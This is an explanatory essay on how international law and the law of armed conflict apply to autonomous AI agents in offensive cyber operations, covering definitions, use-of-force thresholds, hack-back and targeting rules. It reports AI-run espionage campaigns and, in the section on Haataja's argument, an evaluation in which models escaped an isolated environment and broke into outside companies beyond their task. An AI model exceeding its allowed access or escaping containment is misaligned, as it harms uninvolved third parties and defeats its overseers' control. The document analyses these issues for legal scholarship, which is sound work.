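# Legal and technical constraints on autonomous AI agents in offensive cyber operations

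## What autonomous cyber agents are and why their use raises legal questions

An autonomous cyber agent is software that pursues a set goal through computer networks without real-time human direction. Legal writers often call it an "autonomous cyber capability". In an offensive cyber operation, the agent enters another party's systems to gather information or to disrupt, damage or destroy something there. Users of ordinary intrusion tools decide at each stage which machine to enter next and what to do there, but an agent's user makes most of those decisions beforehand or leaves them to the software.

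Armed forces and intelligence services have practical reasons to want autonomous cyber agents. Software can react in milliseconds, sift more data than a human team could read, and keep working in a network that has no connection back to its operators. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (Liivoja and Väljataga, 2021), a collection published by NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, argued that an operator who second-guessed every step would probably defeat the purpose. Governments are already funding work on such agents. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) drew on internal documents to describe a US Army programme codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* notes Australian investment in the same field.

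The legal difficulty is largely due to timing. The law of armed conflict requires people to judge particular targets in particular circumstances, but an agent may act hours or weeks after the last human decision, in a network its operators have never fully seen. Lawyers then have to ask whether that decision was careful enough to cover what the agent did and, if not, who is responsible for the result.

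### Guarino's six points

*Autonomous Intelligent Agents in Cyber Offence* (Guarino, 2013), a paper for the annual cyber conflict conference in Tallinn, was an early attempt to define such an agent. It builds on a definition that Stan Franklin and Art Graesser wrote in the 1990s to distinguish agents from ordinary programs. Four of the points below come from their definition, and Guarino added the last two.

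1. The agent belongs to a particular environment. Outside it, the software may be useless, or may not be an agent at all.
2. It senses that environment and acts on it.
3. It works towards a goal. In warfare, someone assigns it a target.
4. It persists over time, so that its activity has continuity.
5. It holds an internal model of its environment and its goal, together with a measure of performance that ranks some states of the world above others.
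6. It learns. It can revise its model of the world, and possibly its goals and preferences too.

The fifth point borrows from the standard textbook account of a "rational" agent, which predicts how each available action would change its surroundings, scores the predictions, and takes the action with the best expected score. The sixth point matters most legally because Guarino accepted that learning could change the agent's goal, which in an offensive operation means the target. A commander might approve an operation against one system and later find that the software had pursued another.

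Guarino also sorted agents by role, as intelligence or military, and by architecture, as monolithic or decentralised. Intelligence agents collect information, usually do no damage and mostly try to avoid detection, whereas military agents are destructive. A monolithic agent is a single piece of software, or a set of parts that cannot work separately. A decentralised agent spreads its intelligence over many simple, similar components that act together, much as simulated birds form a flock. Guarino's example was a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, built out of agents. It would be hard to disable because defenders would find no central point of control. The owner could also have trouble stopping it, because a stop order must reach every component and a decentralised design does not automatically provide a route.

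The environment makes all this harder. Guarino described cyberspace as deterministic but enormously complex, and said an agent can know only a tiny fraction of its surroundings. Defenders work against the agent, and the network can change during the operation. Commanders therefore face a trade-off. Fixing precise targets in advance helps keep an operation lawful, but giving the agent more freedom lets it exploit opportunities that nobody foresaw. Guarino compared operators of cyber agents to drone pilots, whose distance from the battlefield had raised fears of weaker restraint, but these operators are distant in time as well as space.

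### The broader legal definition

Guarino defined autonomous agents strictly, and in 2013 knew of no software in the public record that met the definition, not even Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. Lawyers have since adopted much broader definitions. For Liivoja and Väljataga, autonomous operation means that a system can perform some task "without requiring real-time interaction with a human operator". Software can meet this definition without an internal model or the capacity to learn, and Stuxnet easily does.

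Autonomy in this sense is a matter of degree and applies to individual functions rather than whole systems. An agent might navigate a network on its own but still wait for a person's approval before deleting anything. The editors chose a broad definition so that the legal analysis would not be limited to problems specific to human-like AI.

In the same collection, Tim McFarland, a specialist in the law of autonomous weapons, explained why even a rigid program belongs in the category. Many programs consist of instructions of the form "if this happens, do that; otherwise do something else". McFarland imagined a cyber weapon that carries a description of one type of database. It damages any system it meets that fits the description, and otherwise keeps searching. The developers selected the targets when they wrote the description, although the weapon may appear to select them itself. On this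 account, autonomy is a form of control that people exercise in advance.

Other writers sort systems into "automatic", "automated" and "autonomous", but disagree about where "autonomous" begins. Some require an ability to adapt, others a certain level of complexity, and others some independence from the operator. McFarland rejected the scheme because it combines two separate variables, the operator's involvement and the sophistication of the software, into one scale. The objection seems right, since a simple worm may run for months with no human contact, while a very capable agent may stop to ask permission every few minutes.

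The legal definition is broad enough to cover software with very different legal risks. A reviewer can read and test the rules of a fixed program, which responds to the same input in the same way each time. Its effects may still surprise people, because the network around it can differ from the one they expected. Adaptive software changes its behaviour as conditions change. Some radars, for example, adjust to background noise within limits that their designers worked out mathematically. Where designers cannot model the environment well enough to calculate such limits, they can train software on examples and rely on it to generalise. Some systems also keep learning in use, so the version that acts may differ from the version that lawyers examined.

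Agents built on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text, make the problem sharper. An operator can give such an agent a goal in ordinary words. The agent plans, tries a step, reads the result and revises the plan, and two runs from the same starting point may take different routes. McFarland maintained that even learning software remains under human control, because the learning process expresses what the operator intended. This is hard to fault as a statement about computers, since no machine acts outside its programming. But nobody wrote a trained model's behaviour line by line, and a reviewer cannot determine it by reading the code. An operator's general intention to disable an enemy network also does very little to establish whether the hospital server attached to it was a lawful target. McFarland also observed that people tend to call a system autonomous when they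 cannot reasonably foresee the exact steps it will take. That practical marker is more useful here, as it fits language-model agents but excludes most simple if-then programs.

Lawyers can use the broad definition to identify which software they need to examine. Guarino's last two points, the internal model and the capacity to learn, better indicate where that examination will be difficult.

### The legal vocabulary

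The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs how war may be fought. It binds both sides, whoever started the fighting, and applies only where an armed conflict exists. A separate set of rules, centred on the United Nations Charter, governs when a state may resort to force. The main written sources of the law of armed conflict are the Hague Convention of 1907, the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and the Additional Protocols of 1977. Many of the other rules come from custom, meaning consistent state practice that states accept as law.

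Additional Protocol I contains most of the modern targeting rules for wars between states. Three of its duties matter constantly for cyber agents. Distinction requires a force to direct attacks only at military objectives and combatants. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Precautions require a force to take feasible steps to verify targets, reduce civilian harm and stop an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Article 36 adds a duty to check the legality of new weapons. The United States never ratified the treaty, though it accepts many of the targeting rules as customary law. Many of these rules apply only to an "attack", which in law means an act of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence, so they normally don't cover an intrusion that only copies files.

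The Tallinn Manual is an expert restatement of how existing international law applies to cyber operations. The first edition appeared in 2013, and a second, which also covers peacetime operations, followed in 2017. Governments and military lawyers consult it widely, but it is not legally binding. It also offers limited guidance on autonomy. Liivoja and Väljataga pointed out that the second edition mentions in its definitions that worms and software agents can operate autonomously, but does not examine the legal consequences.

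They found a similar gap in diplomacy. In the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, delegates avoided the concept of an autonomous cyber weapon. In the parallel talks on cyber security, the chair's summary noted a worry that autonomous features could make technology less predictable, but delegates did not treat autonomy as changing the basic legal questions. Nobody seriously argues that no law applies. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, states in its *Frequently asked questions* that humanitarian law applies to all means and methods of warfare, including AI. The disputes are about how it applies, and some of them are older than AI. At a workshop described in the Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law*, participants returned to the question of whether data is an "object"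 in the legal sense. If it is not, the rules that protect civilian objects may not protect civilian data.

The legal duties fall on people and states. Liivoja and Väljataga argued that the question to ask is whether people can comply with the law while using a machine, not whether the machine itself can comply. They also argued that offensive agents are not necessarily the hardest legal case. Developers usually build an offensive tool for a single operation, so lawyers can study its target and likely effects beforehand. A defensive system that strikes back into an adversary's network has to identify the source of a threat and choose a response on the spot. This contrast made sense in 2021, but it weakens once an attacker can point a general-purpose agent at a new target just by rewriting its instructions.

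### What is publicly known about use in armed conflict

For years, legal writers assumed that nobody had publicly reported the use of an autonomous cyber agent in an armed conflict. The lack of reports was never strong evidence that no agents had been used, because only a few states have acknowledged using cyber operations during armed conflict, even though the ICRC describes such operations as a reality. Since late 2025, the assumption that no use has been reported has become difficult to maintain.

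The first detailed reports concerned espionage outside any war. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, said that in mid-September 2025 it detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using the company's software to run an intrusion campaign. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) presented the case as a fundamental shift. A year later, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covered operations that Anthropic had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CyberScoop reported that one of them was a Russian-aligned espionage campaign that hit more than 20 government and defence organisations across Ukraine and Europe. According to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, the company observed that humans were often overseers rather than hands-on operators. That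 observation covers the campaigns as a group, so it does not establish how much freedom the software had in Ukraine.

In October 2026, *Ukraine Combats AI Cyberattacks* (Ilves and Rogers, 2026) made the more direct claim that hackers associated with Russia's FSB security service or its General Staff use AI agents that move by themselves from machine to machine inside Ukrainian networks. The agents then report to human operators, who decide whether to steal data, plant malware or shut down a service. If this is accurate, autonomous cyber agents have already been used in an international armed conflict. The claim is plausible, but it calls for some caution because the article is a short policy commentary and names no specific incident. The account also shows why autonomy needs to be described function by function, since these agents move through networks on their own while people still decide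 whether to cause harm.

In November 2026, Google's threat intelligence group reported what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, wrote that the attackers used a system dubbed "exploit_agent", and that such tools are faster but leave noisy forensic traces. The hackers' use of Russian is not enough to attribute the attack to the Russian state, and an attack can be fully automated without being part of an armed conflict. There is still no clear public example of an agent that selected a target in wartime and damaged it with no human decision in between.

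A lack of technical ability no longer explains that absence very well. In 2013 Guarino wrote that full automation of exploit development, the making of tools that take advantage of software flaws, was not yet widely available. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release because the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) summarises tests of the model by the UK AI Security Institute, a government evaluator. The model solved 73 per cent of expert-level "capture-the-flag" challenges, which are practice problems in breaking into systems, and was the first to complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion. It struggled against a hardened network with active defenders, which is closer to what a military target would present. Anthropic had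 newer models by that summer, so these results are better read as a lower bound on the abilities of the best systems at the end of 2026.

Lawyers, engineers and governments have proposed constraints that apply at different stages of an agent's development and use. Before an armed force fields an agent, lawyers can review it as a weapon, and its developers can limit its targets, duration, spread and effects. During an operation, commanders can give it orders that software can check, and can ensure that people are able to approve or stop its actions. Afterwards, rules on attribution and responsibility determine which state or person answers for what it did. Governments and model suppliers can also restrict who obtains the most capable systems and for what purposes.

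## Which rules apply, from peacetime intrusion to armed attack

The rules that apply to an autonomous cyber agent depend mainly on what it does to another state. Lawyers generally regard spying on a foreign ministry's network as lawful under international law, whereas an agent that wrecked a nuclear reactor could entitle the victim state to respond with force. Several thresholds lie between those extremes. In United Nations reports of 2013, 2015 and 2021, states agreed that international law applies to their conduct in cyberspace, but no treaty sets specific rules for state cyber operations. Governments therefore argue about how to interpret older rules written for conventional military force.

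### The peacetime thresholds

Sovereignty is the lowest threshold. A state has authority over its territory, including the computers there, and most governments that have published a view accept that a remote operation can violate its sovereignty. Michael Schmitt, who directed the Tallinn Manual project, described two kinds of violation in his chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's collection. The first is causing certain effects within the territory. Physical damage clearly qualifies, and so, on the prevailing view, does permanent loss of function. The second is interfering with or taking over a task that belongs only to government, such as running elections or enforcing the law, and it requires no damage. An agent that entered a foreign server to collect evidence of a crime would violate sovereignty even if it damaged nothing, because only the state where the server is located can authorise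 police work there.

The United Kingdom does not recognise a separate rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace. Its Attorney General said in 2018 that sovereignty is a principle underlying other rules. French and Iranian statements suggest that any unauthorised penetration of their systems is a violation. New Zealand accepts the rule but denies that every intrusion breaks it. An agent that passes silently through a server in Paris and another in Auckland has probably broken the law in France's view but not in New Zealand's.

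The International Court of Justice held in its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment that a state breaches the ban on intervention only if it uses coercion, and directs it at matters the other state may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy. An operation's effects alone are not enough. Governments agree that this rule applies online but differ over what coercion means. Most of the Tallinn Manual's experts required an act that forces a state to do something, or to refrain from it, against its will. Australia and a minority of the experts think depriving the state of control over the matter is enough. On either view, purpose is decisive. Schmitt imagined a state launching a ransomware attack on another country's only international port. The attack would legally be intervention if the state wanted to force a change in trade policy, but not if it simply wanted the money.

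Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state. Many governments compare the "scale and effects" of a cyber operation with those of conventional weapons, so an operation that kills people or destroys property can count as a use of force. Buchan (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* that a growing number of states would include non-physical harm, such as disabling networks or wiping data, if it is comparably serious. Norway and a few others also include widespread economic damage. Buchan considers this too broad because Article 2(4) exists to prohibit violence. The comparison also does not settle how much harm is required, and commentators disagree about whether Article 2(4) covers minor uses of force.

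An "armed attack" gives a state the right to self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. Most states reserve the term for the gravest uses of force, but the United States holds that any use of force qualifies, which would allow a forcible response to less serious operations. New Zealand's example of an armed attack is an operation that disables a reactor's cooling and causes serious damage and loss of life. France would also count operations that cause considerable economic damage. Australia and a few other states also claim a right to act before an attack occurs, when the attacker has clearly committed itself and the victim would otherwise lose its last chance to defend itself effectively.

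### "Attacks" in wartime and the status of data

The law of armed conflict also uses the word "attack", but for a different purpose. An armed attack under the Charter gives a state a right to use force, whereas an attack under Additional Protocol I takes place within an armed conflict and triggers the full targeting rules. In the Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025), Eric Pouw and Peter Pijpers of the Netherlands Defence Academy point out that most offensive cyber operations probably take place in peacetime, when this body of law does not apply. They also count the threshold of armed conflict among the law's lasting problems.

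For operations within a war, Rain Liivoja set out the competing views of "attack" in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026), from the narrowest to the broadest:

1. The operation is reasonably expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy physical objects.
2. It causes a loss of function so serious that someone must replace physical components.
3. It disables a system without any physical damage.
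4. It corrupts or destroys data, even though the system still works.

Each view has some support among states. The Tallinn Manual adopted the first, and most of its experts treated the second as part of the first. Ukraine recently endorsed the same combination. According to the Lieber Institute's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025), the US Defense Department's manual instead treats a cyber operation as an attack when its effects would count as a use of force if produced by physical means.

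The fourth view depends on the old dispute over whether data is an "object". The treaty's drafters in the 1970s could hardly have foreseen how valuable digital records would become. If data is not an object, an agent could erase a country's pension records without triggering the main targeting rules, provided the computers kept running. Experts discussed two compromises at a workshop on AI in cyber operations, which the US Army Cyber Institute and the Netherlands Defence Academy held in November 2025. The Lieber Institute published an account of the workshop. One compromise distinguishes "process data", which would include an AI model, from "content data", which would include the material used to train it. The other would protect only essential data. Participants criticised the second as impractical, partly because nobody can say when data stops being essential. It would be especially unsuitable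 for autonomous agents, which would have to estimate the social value of any files they came across.

Pouw and Pijpers give an example of how these definitions change a state's obligations. Two allies use the same self-directing malware against a common enemy. It disables several military systems, but the disruption spreads to civilian systems and severely affects the population. State A classifies the operation as an attack, so it must verify targets, weigh civilian harm and take other precautions. State B classifies it as an ordinary military operation and recognises only a general duty of constant care towards civilians. Pouw and Pijpers worry that states will design operations to stay just below the threshold for an attack, where they can do great harm with few legal constraints.

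This confusion predates AI. Experts at two meetings in 2025, a Lieber Institute panel in September and the November workshop, largely agreed that AI changes the degree of existing problems rather than their kind. The September panel thought that the use of AI might be irrelevant to whether an operation is an attack, because that depends on the operation's consequences. Some participants in the November workshop were less confident, noting that the technology was changing quickly and that the number of operations might exceed what states could defend against.

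Autonomy gives a new form to the old dispute over how long a civilian's direct participation in hostilities lasts. Civilians lose their protection from attack for that period, but an agent may keep running long after its developer has stopped work. Most attendees at the workshop thought that participation ends when the person no longer controls or oversees the tool, much as it ends for a civilian who plants a bomb and leaves. They disagreed about engineers who remain on call to update a model. Some would suspend protection only while an engineer is changing the system, and others for the whole time the engineer is available, which could be the length of a contract. Liivoja reported that treaty reform is unrealistic for now, so answers will have to come from national positions and military guidance.

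### Haataja's argument from effects

In his Australian Army Research Centre paper, Griffith University lawyer Samuli Haataja makes the clearest case that existing law can handle autonomous agents. He treats an agent as a tool that people use, so its autonomy has no legal significance of its own. For him, an operation's legality depends on its effect in the other state. Like Liivoja and Väljataga, he assumes that states usually build an offensive tool for a single operation. He concludes that they can foresee most of the tool's effects and so design the agent to keep within the law.

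Haataja applies this reasoning to Stuxnet, a worm that damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. Lawyers generally regard that damage as a use of force. It was also an unlawful intervention, because the worm was meant to take the enrichment programme out of Iran's control, even though Iran did not know what was happening. Stuxnet also spread by accident to computers in other countries, where its destructive component did not activate. France would call the spread alone a violation of sovereignty, but New Zealand would not. Haataja argues that if the worm had destroyed equipment there, its makers would have used force against those countries too, because the prohibition on force applies even to unintended damage. The damage would not have counted as intervention, which requires intent.

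Haataja then imagines an "AI Stuxnet" that is given only the goal of disrupting the computers that run the centrifuges and works out its own method. The legal conclusions are the same if the effects are the same. He concedes that such software is more likely to behave unpredictably and cause unintended effects, and he calls for rigorous testing and for limits on how long it runs and how far it spreads.

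This concession weakens the argument more than Haataja acknowledges. His claim that an operation's legal status depends on its effects is well supported, but that helps a state only if someone can predict them. Stuxnet's makers knew the exact equipment they wanted to damage, and the code was inert without it. The operator of a general-purpose agent knows the intended result but not the route, and the agent may enter a supplier, a cloud company or a university in a third country. Each such system makes another state's view of sovereignty relevant.

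In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models broke into outside companies, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, during a cyber evaluation. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* recounts that the models were pursuing a narrow test task and that OpenAI had tried to confine them to an isolated environment. This was a private test rather than a state operation, and a military developer might have contained its agents better. Even so, the incident does not fit Haataja's premise, which requires someone to choose the victims, because nobody chose these companies.

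### Crossing a threshold by accident

Lawyers disagree about whether a state has used force when its agent causes forcible effects that the operators did not intend. Most commentators on Article 2(4) require intent, and Buchan finds that those who examine the question closely tend to require hostile intent towards the particular state harmed. On that view, a state that sends an agent to spy on a rival has not used force if the agent unexpectedly wipes the rival's network. It also has not used force against a third country that its agent hits by mistake.

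These commentators rely heavily on the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which the United States attributed to outdated maps. China protested that the bombing violated its sovereignty and diplomatic law but did not expressly cite the ban on force. Buchan reads the record differently. China said the incident broke international law "[w]hether deliberate or not", and Russia and Iraq both called it a violation of the Charter. The episode seems too ambiguous to settle whether intent is required. Recent government statements are better evidence for Buchan's side. Australia and New Zealand refer to effects that are "intended or reasonably expected", which would make little sense if intent were essential.

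Buchan replaces intent with a two-part test of causation. First, the harm would not have happened without the state's conduct, which is easy to show once a state has launched an agent. Second, a reasonable state in the same position would have expected the forcible effects. This differs from negligence because careful precautions do not excuse a state that could still foresee the harm. For example, a state might slip an agent into the isolated network of a nuclear plant, and a technician might accidentally carry it out to the internet. Buchan would hold the state responsible for the damage elsewhere even if it had taken reasonable steps to contain the agent, because escape was a known risk. But the chain of causation breaks if an adversary sabotages a well-tested agent in an unprecedented way.

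In Buchan's hardest example, a state sends a program to copy data, and the program decides by itself to delete data or shut down networks. He understood this to be beyond current technology. The OpenAI incident came uncomfortably close, since the models attacked companies that their task did not require them to touch. Buchan argues that states should not launch an agent unless they are reasonably confident of how it will behave, and that states that launch one without that confidence should be responsible for any force it uses. This stretches foreseeability a long way. A state may know that its agent is unpredictable without having any reason to expect a particular disaster, and holding it responsible for everything comes close to the strict liability that Buchan says he wants to avoid. This is still a defensible way to allocate risk, because the victim had no say in the launch. Each public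 incident also makes it harder for the next government to claim that it was surprised.

The other thresholds treat accidents differently. Schmitt argues that a state can violate sovereignty through effects that it neither foresaw nor could have foreseen, which is stricter than Buchan's test for force. The rule against intervention is less strict. In Schmitt's example, a state sends an autonomous tool to steal vaccine research. The laboratories discover the breach and shut down to check their data, which delays the vaccine. The state has interrupted a national health response, but the delay is not an unlawful intervention because the state did not mean to coerce anyone.

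In wartime, an agent's unpredictability causes problems before launch as well as afterwards. The Tallinn Manual defines an operation as an attack if it could reasonably be expected to cause injury or damage. A commander who cannot predict where an agent will go may therefore be unable to tell whether the rules on attacks apply. Participants in the November workshop warned that malware able to rewrite its own code is harder to predict in this way, and that available tests often cannot reduce the uncertainty. This is the best reason to doubt that AI changes only the degree of the problem, because the unchanged legal definition depends on a forecast that people may no longer be able to make.

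Governments already write policy around such forecasts. A US presidential memorandum of August 2026 lets approved companies conduct cyber operations against foreign criminal groups under federal control, but rules out operations likely to cause death or serious injury, or to reach the level of a use of force or an armed attack. Just Security warns that keeping an operation below those levels is difficult. A cautious planner would need to stay well below them, particularly when using agents that run for long periods without human input.

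### Automatic hack-back

A hack-back is a counter-intrusion into the system from which an attack appears to come. Governments have an interest in automating hack-backs because human defenders may be too slow. In its cyber strategy, which Just Security quotes, the US promises to use agentic AI to expand network "defense and disruption". Haataja and Schmitt agree that automation raises no new legal question, but both consider an automated hack-back much harder to carry out lawfully than a planned operation.

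Haataja describes a fictional system called Chaos, which guards State A's networks and detects an operation from State B. If Chaos blocks the traffic, it acts only on State A's own equipment and breaks no rule. If it traces the source and gathers intelligence, few states would object. If it disrupts computers in State B, it probably violates State B's sovereignty, and serious physical damage would probably amount to a use of force. State A then needs a legal justification, and Chaos would have to determine whether one exists.

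The first of three possible justifications is a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that a state uses to make another state stop breaking the law. Schmitt explains that it must respond to an unlawful act attributable to a state, must be proportionate to the injury and may not aim to punish. The UN's International Law Commission also expects the victim to give notice, except in urgent cases, which would otherwise rule out an instant reply. Britain, France, the Netherlands and the United States reject a notice requirement where a warning would spoil the response or reveal secret capabilities. A countermeasure may not involve force.

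A plea of necessity can justify action against an unknown attacker, so it does not require attribution. The state must face a grave and imminent danger to an essential interest, have no other way to protect it, and avoid seriously harming the essential interests of other states. According to Schmitt, the first condition depends on the interest at stake rather than the type of facility, so programmers could not encode it accurately as a list of critical infrastructure. A minor intrusion at a nuclear plant, for example, may not endanger anything essential.

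Self-defence would require the most from the software. According to Haataja, Chaos would have to attribute the operation to State B technically and legally, measure its physical and online effects, and decide whether they amounted to an armed attack. It would then have to conclude that blocking the traffic could not stop the attack, that diplomacy offered no alternative, and that its chosen response used no more force than the situation required. Haataja accepts that a system able to do all this could act lawfully. But he doubts that anyone can program the political part of the judgement, since governments decide what to call an armed attack partly based on their wider relations with the other side.

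Anticipatory self-defence is harder still. If Chaos discovered a hidden back door in State A's power grid during tensions with State B, it would have to estimate whether State B meant to use the back door soon. Because Chaos could delete the malicious software, a forcible response would also be very difficult to justify as necessary.

Balsillie Papers' *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* argues that sovereignty and attribution depend on identifiable human intent, which automated defence removes. This overstates the legal gap, since intent is not an element of a sovereignty violation and people still decide to switch the system on. The paper is more persuasive about escalation. Even blocking or rerouting traffic can have effects across borders, and two automated systems could respond to each other several times before any official knew a dispute had begun.

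The state that deployed the system would be responsible for most of the system's errors. The Tallinn Manual's experts would excuse a reasonable mistake of fact about the need for self-defence, although the International Court of Justice has seemed less willing. Most of the experts would not excuse such a mistake for countermeasures, partly to discourage states from using them too readily. Schmitt goes further and thinks a state should bear more of the risk as it gives up more control. A mistake about the law is no excuse. If State A's programmers set Chaos's threshold for an armed attack too low, the system might get every fact right and still use force unlawfully.

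## How the targeting rules apply when software carries out the attack

When a cyber operation in an armed conflict amounts to an attack, the attacker must comply with the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions in Additional Protocol I. The treaty's drafters had in mind commanders who choose a target, order a strike and learn the result fairly soon, a sequence that does not fit an autonomous agent well.

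Suppose State A is at war with State B, whose army tracks its fuel and ammunition in a database. The database runs in a commercial data centre that also hosts a clinic's patient records. State A's commander wants to send an agent to disable the database. The agent may need ten days to find it and will be out of contact for much of that time.

### Distinction

Article 48 allows a force to direct its operations only against military objectives, and Article 52 sets the test for whether an object is one. The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying or disabling it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The planners and the commander judge whether the object meets this test, but it must do so at the moment of the attack. State B's supply database easily meets the test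 while the army relies on it. If the army moves to another system overnight, the old database may be an ordinary civilian object by morning.

The commander also has to decide whether the target is the data centre, some of its machines or only the database. Zhou (2026), in *Upholding IHL protections against the risks of ICT activities in armed conflict*, notes that military use does not always make civilian infrastructure a military objective, and may make only part of a facility one. *Clouds of war*, from the United Nations disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), raises the question of whether data in a shared centre can itself be a lawful target. Governments that do not regard data as an object cannot consistently call the database a military objective, so their commanders would have to name the machines as the target, which the clinic may also use.

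The law is clearer about the clinic. Medical services have special protection, and Zhou reports that this protection is widely recognized as covering the data a protected service relies on. State A therefore may not target the patient records, even if it rejects the general claim that data is an object. The ICRC is developing a digital emblem, a machine-readable equivalent of the red cross that software could check before acting. The emblem would help an agent avoid the clinic, but not the many civilian systems that have no right to display it.

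In Liivoja and Väljataga's collection, the law professor Peter Margulies writes that an agent could breach the rule of distinction by learning from faulty data that civilians are acceptable targets, or by drawing an unreasonable inference about who is taking part in the fighting. He thinks the danger is smaller in cyber operations because they do not target people directly, although an attack on a hospital or a traffic system can still injure them. In State A's case, the agent's most likely mistake is to confuse a clinic's pharmacy system with the army's system, since both list stocks, deliveries and storage sites.

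Better training data would reduce such errors but not remove the underlying problem. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, quoted by Eric Talbot Jensen in the same collection, observes that the law's terms are deliberately vague so that experts can use their judgement, whereas algorithms learn from precise labels. Developers could label thousands of databases as military or civilian, but those labels would describe past use, not the present use that matters under Article 52.

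### Proportionality

Under Article 51, the people who plan and decide on an attack must weigh the civilian harm they expect against the "concrete and direct" military advantage they anticipate. They must do this before launch, using the information reasonably available to them, and again if the facts change. There is no common unit for comparing a military advantage such as delayed ammunition with a civilian harm such as missing patient records, so the conclusion depends on the judgement of a reasonable commander.

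State A's commander knows things about the military advantage that the agent does not. Delaying State B's supplies might be very valuable just before an offensive and nearly worthless a week later. Estimating the harm requires knowledge of the clinic. The ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) states that attackers must assess all reasonably foreseeable direct and indirect effects, including harm to people who depend on the infrastructure for essential services. State A therefore has to consider both the loss of a file and the risk that a patient receives the wrong dose because a doctor cannot open it.

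Software can help with these estimates. An ICRC commentary (2026) describes how civilian planners use machine-learning models to simulate the humanitarian consequences of infrastructure failures, and suggests that similar models could help evaluate attacks on shared infrastructure. The models narrow the range of possibilities without removing uncertainty. State A might use them to estimate how many patients would miss treatment, but could not use them to determine whether that number was excessive. The Lieber Institute's September 2025 panel said that states automating such forecasts must be confident in the underlying information and must protect it from deliberate corruption.

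Lawyers also disagree about how much minor disruption matters. Under the US Defense Department's manual, forces should not cause civilians unnecessary inconvenience through cyber operations, even below the threshold for a use of force. Margulies treats this as evidence of a legal duty, while the lawyer Gary Brown regards it as American policy. Michael Schmitt has proposed, also as policy, that states should refrain from an operation if its concrete negative effects on civilians would be excessive compared with its benefit. The dispute matters for agents because a long search through shared systems could slightly disrupt thousands of people without seriously harming any of them.

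### Precautions

Article 57 first requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, including those that are not attacks. Heather Harrison Dinnis, a specialist in cyber warfare law, gives the example of an agent that corrupts the data an enemy uses to train its AI. If the enemy's system then cannot tell soldiers from civilians, the attacker has breached this duty.

The more specific duties fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm and, if several targets offer a similar advantage, attack the one that endangers civilians least. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones. Margulies points out that this standard rises over time, since new technology becomes cheaper and states have less reason to keep it secret. A commander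 who reasonably skips an expensive check today might therefore be required to carry it out in five years.

The duty to stop an attack after launch is the hardest one to apply to agents. Article 57 requires the attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The treaty does not specify to whom this must become apparent. Suppose the agent reads a file showing that the clinic now shares the army's machines, but no person in State A sees the file. If only human knowledge counts, a state could avoid the duty by cutting contact with its agent.

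The duty of constant care is the best answer to that argument. The Tallinn Manual interprets it as requiring awareness of the situation at all times, not only during preparation, so a commander who arranges not to know has already failed to meet it. The Lieber Institute panel similarly concluded that commanders must watch for signs that a system is behaving in unintended ways and determine in real time whether its use is still lawful. State A's commander could hardly do this with an agent that is out of contact for days.

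### Whether a person must make the judgement

The ICRC holds that the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks must make the legal judgements, in the context of each attack. Greece and Germany have also said that the law requires some human control. Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University and former legal adviser to US commanders, disagrees. He argues that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not require a human to perform it, and that machines may one day perform it at least as well. He thinks the standard should be the best possible application of the law, rather than the best a human can achieve. He cites a 2019 speech in which Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said that human control can be a useful means of following the law but should not be an end in itself.

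Jensen reads "those who plan or decide" broadly to answer the worry that nobody would be accountable. In a cyber attack, the phrase may cover the people who built the tool, mapped the network and installed the software, as well as commanders at several levels who know little about computers. He borrows an example from legal scholar Merel Ekelhof, in which a fighter pilot bombs a target hidden by bad weather. The pilot has not gathered the intelligence or done the legal analysis, and trusts the briefing, the aircraft's computer and the weapon's guidance. Modern forces routinely carry out such attacks, and nobody considers that reliance a reason to call them unlawful.

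The example is good evidence that the person who releases a weapon need not make every judgement, but much weaker evidence that software may make them. A targeting team that included a lawyer had reviewed the pilot's target, the flight took hours rather than days, and the bomb could not switch to a different building on the way. Jensen's reading of the treaty is still plausible, because Article 57 does not make an attack unlawful merely because no person watched it. But his case for machine judgement is about what systems may do in the future, and a state that relied on it now would have to show that its agent could perform the analysis.

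### Deciding before launch

The main proposed solution leaves legal judgements to the commander, who validates the target and decides beforehand whether the expected harm would be excessive. The agent acts only within those findings. It checks whether the facts still match the ones the commander relied on, and stops if they do not. This arrangement suits both fixed programs and sophisticated agents, and it keeps responsibility with the people the treaty addresses.

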